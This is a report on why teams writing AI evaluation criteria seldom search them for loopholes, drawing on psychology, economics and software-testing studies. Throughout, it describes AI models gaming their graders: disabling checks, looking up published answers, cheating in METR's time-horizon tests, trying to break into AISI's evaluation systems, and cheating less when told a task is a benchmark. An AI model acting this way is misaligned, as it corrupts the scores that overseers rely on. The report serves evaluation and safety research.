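# Organisational barriers to adversarial thinking in writing AI evaluation criteria

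## What evaluation criteria are and how they are gamed

An AI evaluation is a test of how well an AI system does something, such as repairing faulty software or refusing dangerous requests. Some evaluations are public benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare their systems. Others are private tests that a company writes for its own product. Either kind needs an evaluation criterion, a stated rule for what counts as good performance. The rule might be a line in a rubric ("the answer gives a source for each claim") or a numerical pass mark. A grader, which can be a program, another AI model or a person, then applies the rule and gives the score.

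Gaming a criterion means getting a high score without doing what its writers wanted it to measure. When an AI system does this, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. Gaming exploits loopholes, which are gaps between the written criterion (or its grader) and the intention behind it. Adversarial thinking is the deliberate search for these loopholes, but many teams that write criteria never ask how something could satisfy a rule and still defeat its purpose.

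### From a quality to a pass mark

People who talk about evaluation tend to run four different things together. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, an interview study of teams building products on language models, pull them apart. A construct is the quality a team cares about, such as accuracy or helpfulness. A measurement turns that quality into something observable, for instance an expert's judgement. A metric is a measurement that yields a number, and a criterion sets the level that counts as good. In their example accuracy is the construct, the F1 score is a metric that stands for it, and "F1 above 0.95" is the criterion. (Engineers also use "accuracy" as the name of a metric, the share of answers that are right. Here it has its everyday sense.)

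*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Researchers can still check whether several tests of the same construct agree. If the benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together to some degree. Such agreement is only limited evidence, because two benchmarks with the same loophole would also agree.

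A loophole can enter at each step, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company wants software that picks out complaints from its incoming email. The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of flagged emails that really are complaints, with recall (R), the share of complaints that the software flagged. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which equals 1 when the software makes no mistakes and drops sharply if either P or R is low.

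Criteria can fail because the team chose the wrong construct, meaning the quality to be measured. The team writes down "accuracy", but the customer-service staff need every urgent complaint to be read within a week. Software can meet the team's definition of accuracy and still be almost useless to the staff.

Next, the team needs emails with known answers to measure how well a program does, so it takes a batch from the archive. Most complaints there arrived through a web form that put the word "Complaint" in the subject line, so a program that reads only the subject line will look excellent. Something very similar has happened in medicine. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a study by John Zech and colleagues of models trained to spot pneumonia in chest scans. The models learned to identify scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and did much worse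 on unfamiliar scans.

The metric also has a flaw. If 95 of every 100 emails in the test batch are complaints, a program that labels every email a complaint has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.974. It passes without reading the emails, and would do so on any batch with more than about 90.5% complaints. A trivial program like this, run only to see what score the grader gives it, is called a do-nothing baseline, and it takes almost no effort to try.

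The company also has to choose a pass mark. Suppose 20 of 1,000 complaints report an injury. Software that misses all 20 and gets everything else right has an F1 of about 0.99, well above the pass mark. By setting the mark there, the company has decided, probably without noticing, that missing every injury is acceptable. Van der Maden and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a value judgement, separate from the choice of what to measure and how.

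Real teams do lose track of these steps. When Zhou and colleagues asked 18 practitioners about quality goals, in earlier interviews summarised by van der Maden and colleagues, they heard about perplexity, a metric of how well a model predicts text. Most of the sample was academic and the interviews predate the boom in language models, so the finding may not describe a product team today. The confusion still matters for loopholes, because a team that treats the metric as the quality itself has nothing to check the metric against. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, warns of the same problem in published benchmarks, where a weak link between a task and what it supposedly measures can go unnoticed and lead to poorly supported scientific claims.

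### Two forms of cheating

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models and works on methods for measuring them, has published the most usable account of cheating during a test. Writing for CAISI, Hamin and Edelman say that a model cheats on an evaluation when it exploits a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They divide this cheating into two types.

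Solution contamination occurs when a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. For example, an AI agent (a model that can use tools over many steps) asked to fix a bug in an old version of a program might download the newer version and read how someone else fixed it. Grader gaming occurs when a model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. For example, an agent asked to fix the cause of a failing check might switch off the check instead.

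CAISI found both solution contamination and grader gaming in its own logs. It distinguishes solution contamination from the better-known training-data contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions in training. An agent with internet access can look up an answer that someone published long after its training ended. CAISI attributes grader gaming to a mismatch: the evaluator wants the agent to fix the issue, but the grader checks only that the code passes the unit tests, which are small automatic checks on parts of a program. Code that passes the tests usually fixes the issue, but not always.

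Definitions of cheating differ. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as taking a shortcut that falls outside a task's scope or that the task's rules explicitly forbid. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* defines it by the evaluator's intent alone, regardless of whether the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. AISI's definition suits someone deciding how far to trust a model, but CAISI's is better for deciding how far to trust a criterion, because a loophole that nobody thought to forbid spoils a score as much as a forbidden one. Loopholes also skew comparisons between models because, as CAISI points out, they in effect penalise those that stick more closely to the intent of their instructions.

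### Who does the gaming

The AI system under test is the most obvious party to game a criterion, and it can do so without intending to. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) illustrates the classic case, in which an agent that earns points for progress travels in circles, collecting the same points repeatedly without ever reaching its goal. The points come from a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. According to the same paper, people generally discover loopholes after the fact, when they notice odd behaviour and then realise that the reward function encourages it. This works badly for subtle loopholes, which lower performance without producing behaviour as conspicuous as travelling in circles.

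A developer can also game a score unintentionally by training towards it. Rogero retells an incident that OpenAI described in April 2026. The company had built a reward model, an AI grader used in training, to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" persona. The grader was meant to measure that personality, but it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The chatbot learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of those answers to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up with an apparent fixation on small mischievous creatures.

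The team that reports a result can also game the criteria. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how cheating was counted. It was about 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with the cheating attempts excluded, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. A team with a product to sell could have published only one of them without telling an outright lie.

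When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This principle, called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart, covers all three cases. It can apply even when nobody acts in bad faith.

### Attacking the ruler and attacking the thing measured

Most AI companies already employ red teams, groups whose job is to attack something in order to find its weaknesses. In AI, the target is nearly always a model. For example, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a public contest, relaunched in October 2026, that offers $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading companies, which means getting them to do what their safeguards should prevent.

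Red-teaming a criterion means looking for ways a system could score well on a test and still be dangerous or useless, whereas red-teaming a model means trying to make it do something harmful, such as give dangerous advice. Suppose a test counts only successful jailbreaks, and fewer is better. A model that refused every request, even harmless ones, would get a perfect score. More jailbreak attempts would not reveal this problem, because the flaw is in the scoring rule, which those attempts don't test. A team can therefore red-team its models every week without ever checking its criteria for flaws like this.

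The distinction applies even to tests of cheating. Gray Swan also publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

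But a cheating rate is itself a score, and a model might get a low one by recognising the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It doesn't show that Gray Swan's figures are wrong, but it is a reason to ask, for any such figure, whether the model would behave the same way if it thought the task was real work.

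### Why loopholes matter more now

A sloppy criterion used to be fairly safe because the models under test couldn't exploit it, but current models can. AISI did not instruct any model to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations, yet every model it examined tried to at least some of the time. In one case, the evaluators had misconfigured a task so that it had no solution. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

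Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no instruction against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so more than a third of the passes were not evidence of skill. Instructions against cheating, the strictest of which warned that it would mean automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest wording, and four cheated more with an instruction than without one.

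It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no clear trend, and Rogero cites conflicting results. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception, while the SpecBench study found that more capable models cheat less. Rogero is more confident that the cheating becomes more sophisticated, which would make it harder to catch. On this evidence, a team can't assume that its loopholes will be harmless with the next generation of models.

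Developers use evaluation scores to decide what safeguards a release needs. OpenAI classed its GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement, and matched the safeguards to each model's profile. When METR could not get a sound time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model could not automate AI research. Buyers also depend on scores, and Hamin and Edelman warn that cheating makes evaluation results a worse guide to decisions about adopting AI in the real world. *Measuring what Matters* observes that benchmarks also help determine which improvements developers consider useful.

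### What evidence there is

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which AI systems completed a task as defined but did not do what the researchers wanted. It reports that most experienced developers have come to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions, and it recommends that a new objective "remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation". If experienced developers expect loopholes, ignorance alone does not explain the failure to look for them.

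The evidence on that question is patchy and comes from several fields. Researchers have proposed theories about why groups avoid attacking their own work, tested whether people look for failures unprompted, run trials of exercises in which a group imagines that its plan has failed, and interviewed professional evaluators and red-teamers. Audits such as BenchJack have searched published benchmarks for loopholes. Organisations have described how systems gamed the organisations' criteria, and a few have written procedures for attacking a criterion before anyone uses it. Much of the work on human behaviour comes from software testing, security and the psychology of planning, so it applies to AI evaluation only by analogy.

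Direct studies of teams attacking their own criteria are scarce. The closest is *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which observed experts designing reward functions under controlled conditions. The experts tended to judge how good each action was compared with the others, and this habit led them to write invalid specifications. Learning algorithms add up rewards over a whole run, so rewards that seem right for each action can favour the wrong behaviour overall. For example, if a robot earns a little for each moment it spends near a door and a larger prize for going through, both rewards look sensible, but a robot that hovers by the door for long enough collects more than one that leaves. The experts also tuned their reward functions too closely to the particular learning algorithm they were using. The study is good evidence that skilled people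 write loopholes into their criteria, but it leaves open whether the same people would have found the faults if they had been given an hour to look for them.

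## Theories of why teams do not attack their own criteria

Giving the reward designers in Booth and Knox's study an hour to look for faults would have helped only if they looked in the right places, wanted to find faults, felt able to report them, and worked somewhere that would act on what they reported. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have theories about how each of these conditions fails, though most were writing about other kinds of work, such as nursing, teaching or factory production.

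### Testing a rule with cases that fit it

Wason (1960, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

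One 19-year-old tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5. All four fitted the rule, and she announced that each number was two more than the last. She was told that this was wrong, so she tried 2 6 10 and 1 50 99, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. After 3 10 17 and 0 3 6, she announced that the gaps were equal, which is almost the same rule. She found the real rule after 17 minutes, by trying 1 4 9. Until her third announcement, every set she tried fitted both her current guess and the real rule, so she could not learn from the answers that her guess was too narrow.

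Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Twenty-two got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. Those six had tried eight sets on average before announcing, against 3.7 for the 22. They had also been more likely to try sets that conflicted with their own stated reasons. Their average ratio of conflicting sets to agreeing sets was 1.79, against 0.24 for the others.

Psychologists came to call this confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, think the name is misleading. They describe a positive test strategy, in which people check the cases they expect to have the property in question. Whether this is a mistake depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. Suppose a manufacturer believes that television advertising works for its products. If in fact any visual advertising works, more television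 commercials will never reveal the error, because they will all succeed. But if only prime-time commercials work, trying television commercials is the only way to find out.

Klayman and Ha also show that the strategy is often efficient. Suppose a share p of all cases have the property, and the guess picks out about the same share. The guess then wrongly includes about as many cases as it wrongly excludes, but the wrong inclusions are among a fraction p of the cases and the wrong exclusions are among the remaining 1 − p. A positive test is therefore about (1 − p)/p times as likely as a negative one to expose an error. If one case in ten has the property, a positive test is about nine times as likely to do so.

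An evaluation criterion is also a guess that whatever passes is good. It has a loophole if some bad outputs pass. A team can find loopholes by checking whether any outputs that passed are bad, or by giving the grader known bad outputs to see whether any pass. Writing a few model answers and confirming that they score well tests only whether the criterion is too strict. That is worth knowing, but no number of good answers will show that the criterion is too lax. For example, a team could confirm that fifty well-built complaint filters reach the F1 pass mark without discovering that a do-nothing baseline reaches it too.

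Klayman and Ha treat inspecting cases that fit the rule and starting from known examples of the property as two parts of the same strategy, positive testing. The usual advice to "try to disconfirm" is therefore too vague to help here, because inspecting the outputs that passed is a positive test and is exactly what a criterion needs. But the (1 − p)/p calculation assumes that cases turn up more or less at random. The passing outputs available to a team probably come from honest attempts, whereas a system trained against the grader will drift towards whatever scores well, including outputs that nobody thought to sample.

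Wason's own results suggest that the habit does not go very deep. Of the thirteen students who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten got it right at the next attempt and three made no further announcement. Klayman and Ha also describe a version of the puzzle by Tweney and colleagues in which people did much better. The experimenter labelled every set "DAX" or "MED" instead of answering yes or no. People used even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for examples of each.

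That result suggests that teams could be taught the skill by writing a second rule, for outputs that pass but shouldn't, and then looking for examples of it. The students' quick recovery after a wrong announcement is also the best objection to habit as a full explanation, because experienced AI developers already expect loopholes and so have in effect had their own wrong announcement. A partial defence of the theory is that Wason's students heard at once that they were wrong, while a benchmark developer may wait years to find out. As Wason put it, "in real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences". Experiments with software testers resemble the work of evaluation teams more closely than number puzzles solved alone.

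### Who pays for a loophole

Economists would look at the time people stand to lose. In an example with invented numbers, an engineer has written a criterion due out next week. There is a 40% chance that it contains a serious loophole, which two days of searching would certainly find. Fixing it would take the engineer another ten days of rework and delay. If the loophole stays in, colleagues who rely on the score will lose 60 days to bad decisions, and there is a 20% chance that someone traces the trouble back to the engineer, who then loses 15 days putting it right.

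| | Expected cost to the engineer | Expected cost to colleagues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 days | 0 | 6 days |
| Don't search | 0.4 × 0.2 × 15 = 1.2 days | 0.4 × 60 = 24 days | 25.2 days |

If the engineer searches for loopholes, the organisation gains 19.2 days and the engineer loses 4.8. This is because the engineer loses 6 days by searching and 1.2 by not searching. Four of those 6 days come from finding something, so the engineer would still be better off not searching even if the search took no time. That could explain why a team would skip even a do-nothing baseline, which takes almost no effort to run. If someone traced every loophole to its author, the engineer's loss from not searching would rise to 6 days, and the engineer would only break even by searching.

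Ordinary performance pay can make this worse, for a reason that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out in general form. They begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents of the idea argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to teach the basic skills on the test. (Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.)

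In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer sees only noisy measures of the results. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus based on those measures. The worker chooses the efforts t that maximise αμ(t) − C(t), where μ(t) is the expected measured performance, α is the bonus rate on each measure, and C(t) is the worker's personal cost of effort. If that cost depends only on total effort, a higher bonus for one task draws effort away from the others. The best bonus for an easily measured task therefore shrinks as the competing tasks get harder to measure, and it can fall to zero, leaving only the fixed wage.

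It is easier to measure whether people release an evaluation on time than how well they search it for loopholes. A loophole caught before release leaves little trace, and a search that found nothing looks much like no search at all. By this reasoning, an organisation that praises people for the number of evaluations they ship gives them an incentive to skip the search.

A bonus for each loophole found would encourage engineers to attack their own criteria if it were worth more than 12 days in the invented example, but it would also give them a reason to write loopholes in. Holmstrom and Milgrom's results suggest two safer arrangements: weakening the reward for speed, or splitting the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and someone else does the rest. Under the second arrangement, the criterion's author would ship it and a colleague with no stake in the release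 date would attack it.

The example leaves out that many people who write tests want them to be sound. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for this. When worker and employer want the same thing, the best contract has no performance pay, and the worker does the right thing anyway. An engineer who cared about colleagues' lost days as much as their own would search for loopholes without a bonus. The example also doesn't cover someone who has never imagined a loophole, who puts its probability at zero and isn't making a trade-off. An observer couldn't tell that person from one who weighed the trade-off and decided not to look.

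Developers whose systems are tested also respond to incentives. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a well-meaning evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer who wants a high score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Without any cheating, the developer's system really improves at the published tasks, but the developer neglects the qualities that the test leaves out.

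Truong and colleagues propose keeping the tasks private and drawing from them at random. A developer who can't predict the test does best to prepare for everything that might be on it, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of. But each round reveals some of the evaluator's tasks. Truong and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting loss that is proportional to kt/(kt + N), where k tasks are drawn in each of t rounds from a universe of N. With 400 tasks and 20 drawn each time, this bound reaches half its maximum after 20 rounds. The lasting solution is to keep correcting the test with outside information, such as users' reports of failures. In simulations built on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, evaluators did worst when they revealed many tasks and updated slowly, which Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do by default.

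The drawbacks of secrecy are that outsiders find it harder to audit a private test and that scores from small random samples are noisier. The model also can't explain why real evaluators neglect their criteria, because it assumes that evaluators always mean well. But it does show why the neglect matters. If an evaluator doesn't ask what a criterion misses, a developer who may know more about the subject has a strong incentive to exploit the gap.

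### Saying that someone could cheat

Team members who see a loophole may keep quiet because pointing it out can sound like an accusation or an admission. Suppose someone says, "A model could pass this by copying the expected output from the test file." The colleague who wrote the test may hear that the work was careless, and a colleague whose model has just topped the test may hear that the result is fake. Others may wonder how the speaker thought of the loophole, particularly if the speaker has also submitted a model.

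Something similar happens in public administration. *Policy Workaround Stories are Valuable Evaluative Indicators* concerns people who evade or break rules to get their jobs done. Their stories are useful because the most frequently reported workarounds point to the flawed parts of a policy. But the stories emerge in confidential interviews, and the question in the paper's subtitle is whether anyone should tell them.

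Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, supplies the main theory of why people admit errors and ask for help in some teams but not in others. Doing either can make a person look incompetent to people who may decide on promotions. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that it is safe to take this kind of risk with one another, and it can differ between teams in the same organisation. In an earlier hospital study by Edmondson, a nurse on one team said that you were never afraid to tell the manager about a drug error, while a nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

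Edmondson then studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she calls learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and experimenting, and teams that did more of this performed better. Confidence in the team's ability made no difference once she controlled for psychological safety. These are associations, so some of the effect may run the other way, with good results making teams feel safer. Edmondson also distinguishes safety from closeness. A close-knit team may be less willing to disagree, so a group's friendliness is not good evidence that its members would speak up.

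*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) examines whole organisations where employees widely keep problems to themselves. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the argument, attributes much of this silence to senior managers, who fear criticism from below and tend to believe that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a healthy sign. If someone objects to a plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues may also conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the objection was the reason, and the story spreads. Of the working MBA students Morrison and Milliken interviewed, 85% had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work.

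Fear isn't the only reason people stay silent. NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* includes an excerpt about a study of 40 employees at knowledge companies, most of whom had kept concerns from their supervisors. The third most common reason was that speaking up would change nothing. Protecting people from reprisal doesn't help if they believe this. They need to see a criterion change after somebody complains about it. A more basic objection is that people can only keep quiet about problems they have noticed. If team members feel completely safe speaking up but test criteria only with model answers, they will have nothing to report.

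Morrison and Milliken suggest rewarding people who bring bad news and letting them do so anonymously, and both remedies apply easily to loopholes that people have noticed. *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, from the Institute for Public Relations, adds that employers should remove employees' fear of being labelled negatively. Assigning someone to propose cheats might do this better than reassurance, because thinking of them would be that person's job.

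### Reviews that exist to be seen

An organisation can require every criterion to pass an adversarial review and still publish criteria full of loopholes. Sociologists have called this kind of gap decoupling since the 1970s, when John Meyer and Brian Rowan described organisations that adopt a policy to look legitimate and then don't carry it out. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) call this policy–practice decoupling. They argue that means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out the policy but the activity has little to do with the policy's purpose, has become more common and does more damage.

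A release form might include the question "Could a model game this criterion?" Teams may ignore the form, but they can also follow the policy fully, with everybody writing "No" and a reviewer signing every form, and still catch nothing. Bromley and Powell expect this second problem where people can't easily see whether an activity works. Loophole reviews fit that description well, because a review may find nothing either because the criterion is sound or because the review was poor. In such conditions, they argue, organisations build ever more complicated internal structures, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their main goals.

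Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, apply both ideas to the red-teaming of AI models. They suggest that red-teaming can become a formality that uses up effort on compliance, and that fear for their reputation gives companies a reason to adopt safety policies they don't put into practice. This argument comes from earlier research and precedes their own interviews. Some red-teamers elsewhere report being told to let the defenders win, which would be a very crude form of decoupling.

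Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object that the two gaps share little besides the name. A policy that nobody follows is a matter of appearances, and outsiders who look closely will punish it, whereas a practice that doesn't work is a technical failure that calls for a better practice. The distinction matters for evaluation teams because publicity might shame a company into holding its reviews but could not make the reviewers any better at finding loopholes.

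They also complain that the theory treats decoupling as permanent. Research on corporate responsibility suggests that critics can hold companies to their public promises until the practice catches up, so a review that began for show might become a real one. A hollow review also need not be cynical. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons, sometimes deliberately and sometimes not.

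If decoupling is the problem, more reviews won't help, and somebody has to check what the existing ones achieve. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly argues that research on corporate responsibility should move on from whether companies carry out their activities to what effect those activities have. An evaluation team could plant known loopholes in draft criteria and count how many the reviewers catch, though reviewers could learn to spot planted loopholes and little else.

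### Four predictions

All four explanations could be true of the same team. Each suggests a different remedy, and different kinds of results would count against it.

| Explanation | What should help | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking habits | Teach people to look for outputs that pass and shouldn't | People who know how to attack a criterion still don't do it |
| Incentives | Reward the search with time and credit, or give it to someone with no stake in the release | Teams with time, credit and no deadline find no more loopholes than before |
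| Silence | Protect the people who report loopholes, and act on the reports | Safe, anonymous channels stay empty while outsiders keep finding loopholes |
| Decoupling | Check results by counting what reviews catch | Organisations that measure their reviews catch no more than those that merely hold them |

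## Experiments on whether people look for failures unprompted

Testing software is a lot like checking an evaluation criterion. The tester gets a specification, a written account of what a program should do, and has to think of situations in which the program might go wrong. The specification mentions some of those situations but omits many. Experiments on testers therefore bear on two of the explanations above, that people habitually test the cases that fit and that they would look harder with more time.

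### The Oulu experiment

*The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing* (Salman, 2019), a doctoral thesis, includes an experiment that Salman and two colleagues ran at the University of Oulu in Finland. They gave 43 first-year master's students in a software quality course a screenshot and the written requirements of MusicFone, an application that recommends artists based on the one now playing, lists their upcoming concerts and plans a trip to them. The students wrote test cases on paper, each with a description, an input and the expected output, but did not run them.

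The researchers sorted the test cases into consistent tests, which check something the requirements state, and inconsistent tests, which check something they leave open. If the requirements state that a phone-number field rejects letters, typing letters into it is a consistent test. If they state only that the field accepts digits, typing the plus sign that begins an international number is an inconsistent test. Despite their name, inconsistent tests don't contradict the requirements, and the researchers discarded any tests that did. One student tested whether MusicFone could connect to the music website Last.fm at all, which the requirements assumed. Another tested whether the trip planner could handle a user who changed location.

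After the researchers had removed 14 tests that were wrong, repeated or in conflict with the requirements, 371 remained, by 42 students. (One student had written only three tests, all of them unusable.) To score the students, the researchers also needed a list of the tests that somebody could have written. They drew one up themselves and added 13 good ideas from the students, which gave 18 consistent tests and 50 inconsistent ones. The bias score is

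z = c/C − ic/IC

where c and ic are the numbers of consistent and inconsistent tests that a student wrote, and C and IC are the totals on the list, 18 and 50. A student who wrote seven consistent tests and two inconsistent ones would score 7/18 − 2/50 = 0.39 − 0.04 = 0.35. A score of 1 means that the student wrote every consistent test on the list and no inconsistent ones, and a score of 0 means equal coverage of both kinds.

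Every student scored above zero. The lowest score was 0.062.

That is less damning than it sounds, because the formula makes it very hard to score zero. The students wrote about nine usable tests each. Someone who wrote nine would have needed at least seven inconsistent ones to score zero, and a student who wrote five of each kind would still score 0.18. The list of inconsistent tests also has no natural end, since people can always think of something else that a specification leaves out, and each addition raises the scores. The plain counts are better evidence. A few students wrote almost as many inconsistent tests as consistent ones, but as a group they wrote far more consistent ones. The effect size r was about 0.6, and researchers usually call anything above 0.5 large.

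In every lecture, the teachers had taught the students to think up inconsistent tests and encouraged them to do so, and the class had practised on a different specification and discussed the results. The students' tests were still heavily imbalanced, which counts against the simplest version of the habit theory, in which people neglect inconsistent tests because nobody has told them about them. The experiment had no untaught group, so it can't show whether the teaching helped. A direct assignment might work better than general encouragement, but the researchers didn't tell anyone on the day to write a certain number of inconsistent tests.

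Knowing about confirmation bias may not be enough to make people look for failures either. *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing* surveyed 60 software practitioners and found that they were generally aware of confirmation bias and several other biases.

### Does more time help?

The Oulu researchers also randomly split the students into two groups. One group had 30 minutes and heard three reminders of how much time was left, while the other had 60 minutes and no reminders. In a pilot, people had needed about 45 minutes on average. The first group felt more rushed, with a median rating of 83 on a 100-point scale, compared with 55 in the second group.

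Even so, the researchers detected no difference in bias between the groups. The students given an hour wrote 197 usable tests, and the rushed group, with half the time, wrote 174. Of the 23 extra tests, 21 were consistent, so the additional time mostly produced more tests of the kind students were already writing. Six of the 21 students given an hour stopped early.

The Oulu result suggests that giving an evaluation team a later deadline won't by itself lead them to search for loopholes. It doesn't fully test the incentive theory, though, because the students gained nothing by finding a gap. The exercise was ungraded, and their bonus marks were for taking part.

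Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, later repeated the experiment three times and analysed all four together. The joint results again showed a significant bias but, unlike the earlier results, also showed that time pressure significantly increased it. Twelve practitioners whom Salman interviewed for the thesis had also named time pressure as a major cause.

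These findings conflict less than they appear to. An experiment with 21 people in each group would miss a medium-sized effect about half the time, and the Oulu researchers warned that they might have missed one. The rushed students also had little room to do worse, because even the unhurried ones wrote few inconsistent tests. The pooled result deserves more weight on whether pressure makes things worse on average. But the results differed from site to site, and Salman and colleagues could not trace the differences to any site feature they examined, so a team can't assume it would see the average effect in its own office.

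Time pressure seems to increase the bias, but removing the pressure does not seem to eliminate it. The 2023 paper suggests automating the consistent tests so that people can spend their time on the inconsistent ones, which fits both findings. An evaluation team could similarly automate its checks that good answers pass and reserve some hours solely for finding loopholes.

Handing the whole job to an AI model may not avoid the problem. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* (Salman, Waseem and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary evidence of the same bias in test cases designed by ChatGPT-4.0. That model is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it is still a reason to check what kind of tests a model writes when given only the specification. The paper notes a lack of strategies for reducing the bias in testing and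 proposes a system of cooperating AI agents as a remedy.

### Expertise and fuller specifications

Experts might do better than the students in the Oulu study, more than 80% of whom had less than six months' experience of testing.

Experiments from the 1990s suggest that people look for failures unprompted to some extent. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people of varying expertise tended to test only the functions that the specification said the software should have. This is the positive test strategy again, in a more practical setting than number puzzles. More expert testers and people with more complete specifications used it less, but they still used it.

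Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues (2005) report in *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* that, across their studies, testers ran about four tests meant to show that the program worked for every one that challenged it. The "advanced" testers in this line of research were mostly senior undergraduates and graduate students in computer science, so its evidence on expertise doesn't cover people with decades in the job.

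Calikli and Bener measured the bias with puzzles adapted from Wason's and found that years of developing or testing software made no difference, although people employed as researchers showed less bias than people in other jobs. This doesn't strictly conflict with the result from Teasley's group, which looked at the tests people chose rather than how they reasoned about puzzles. But given both results, a team seems unlikely to lose the habit just by writing a lot of evaluations.

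The finding about specifications is more useful, because a team can change its specification in an afternoon. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) asked testers to talk aloud as they worked. The results supported the idea that the specification drives the hypotheses people test. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one and still showed positive test bias.

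If people mostly test what the specification describes, then its contents matter. Some specifications in these studies only outlined the features, some also described how the program should handle valid input, and the fullest covered invalid input as well. The fullest version gives testers a list of things that should fail. By the Oulu definitions, someone who works through that list is still only writing consistent tests, but keeping to the specification does much less harm when it covers invalid input.

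A rubric can work the same way. People checking the rubric line from the start of this report, "the answer gives a source for each claim", will probably try an answer with sources and perhaps one without. If the rubric adds that an answer must fail when its sources don't exist or don't support the claim, they will probably try those cases too. This resembles the DAX and MED version of Wason's puzzle, where people did better once they had a second rule to look for. However, somebody has to think of each failure before the rubric can list it.

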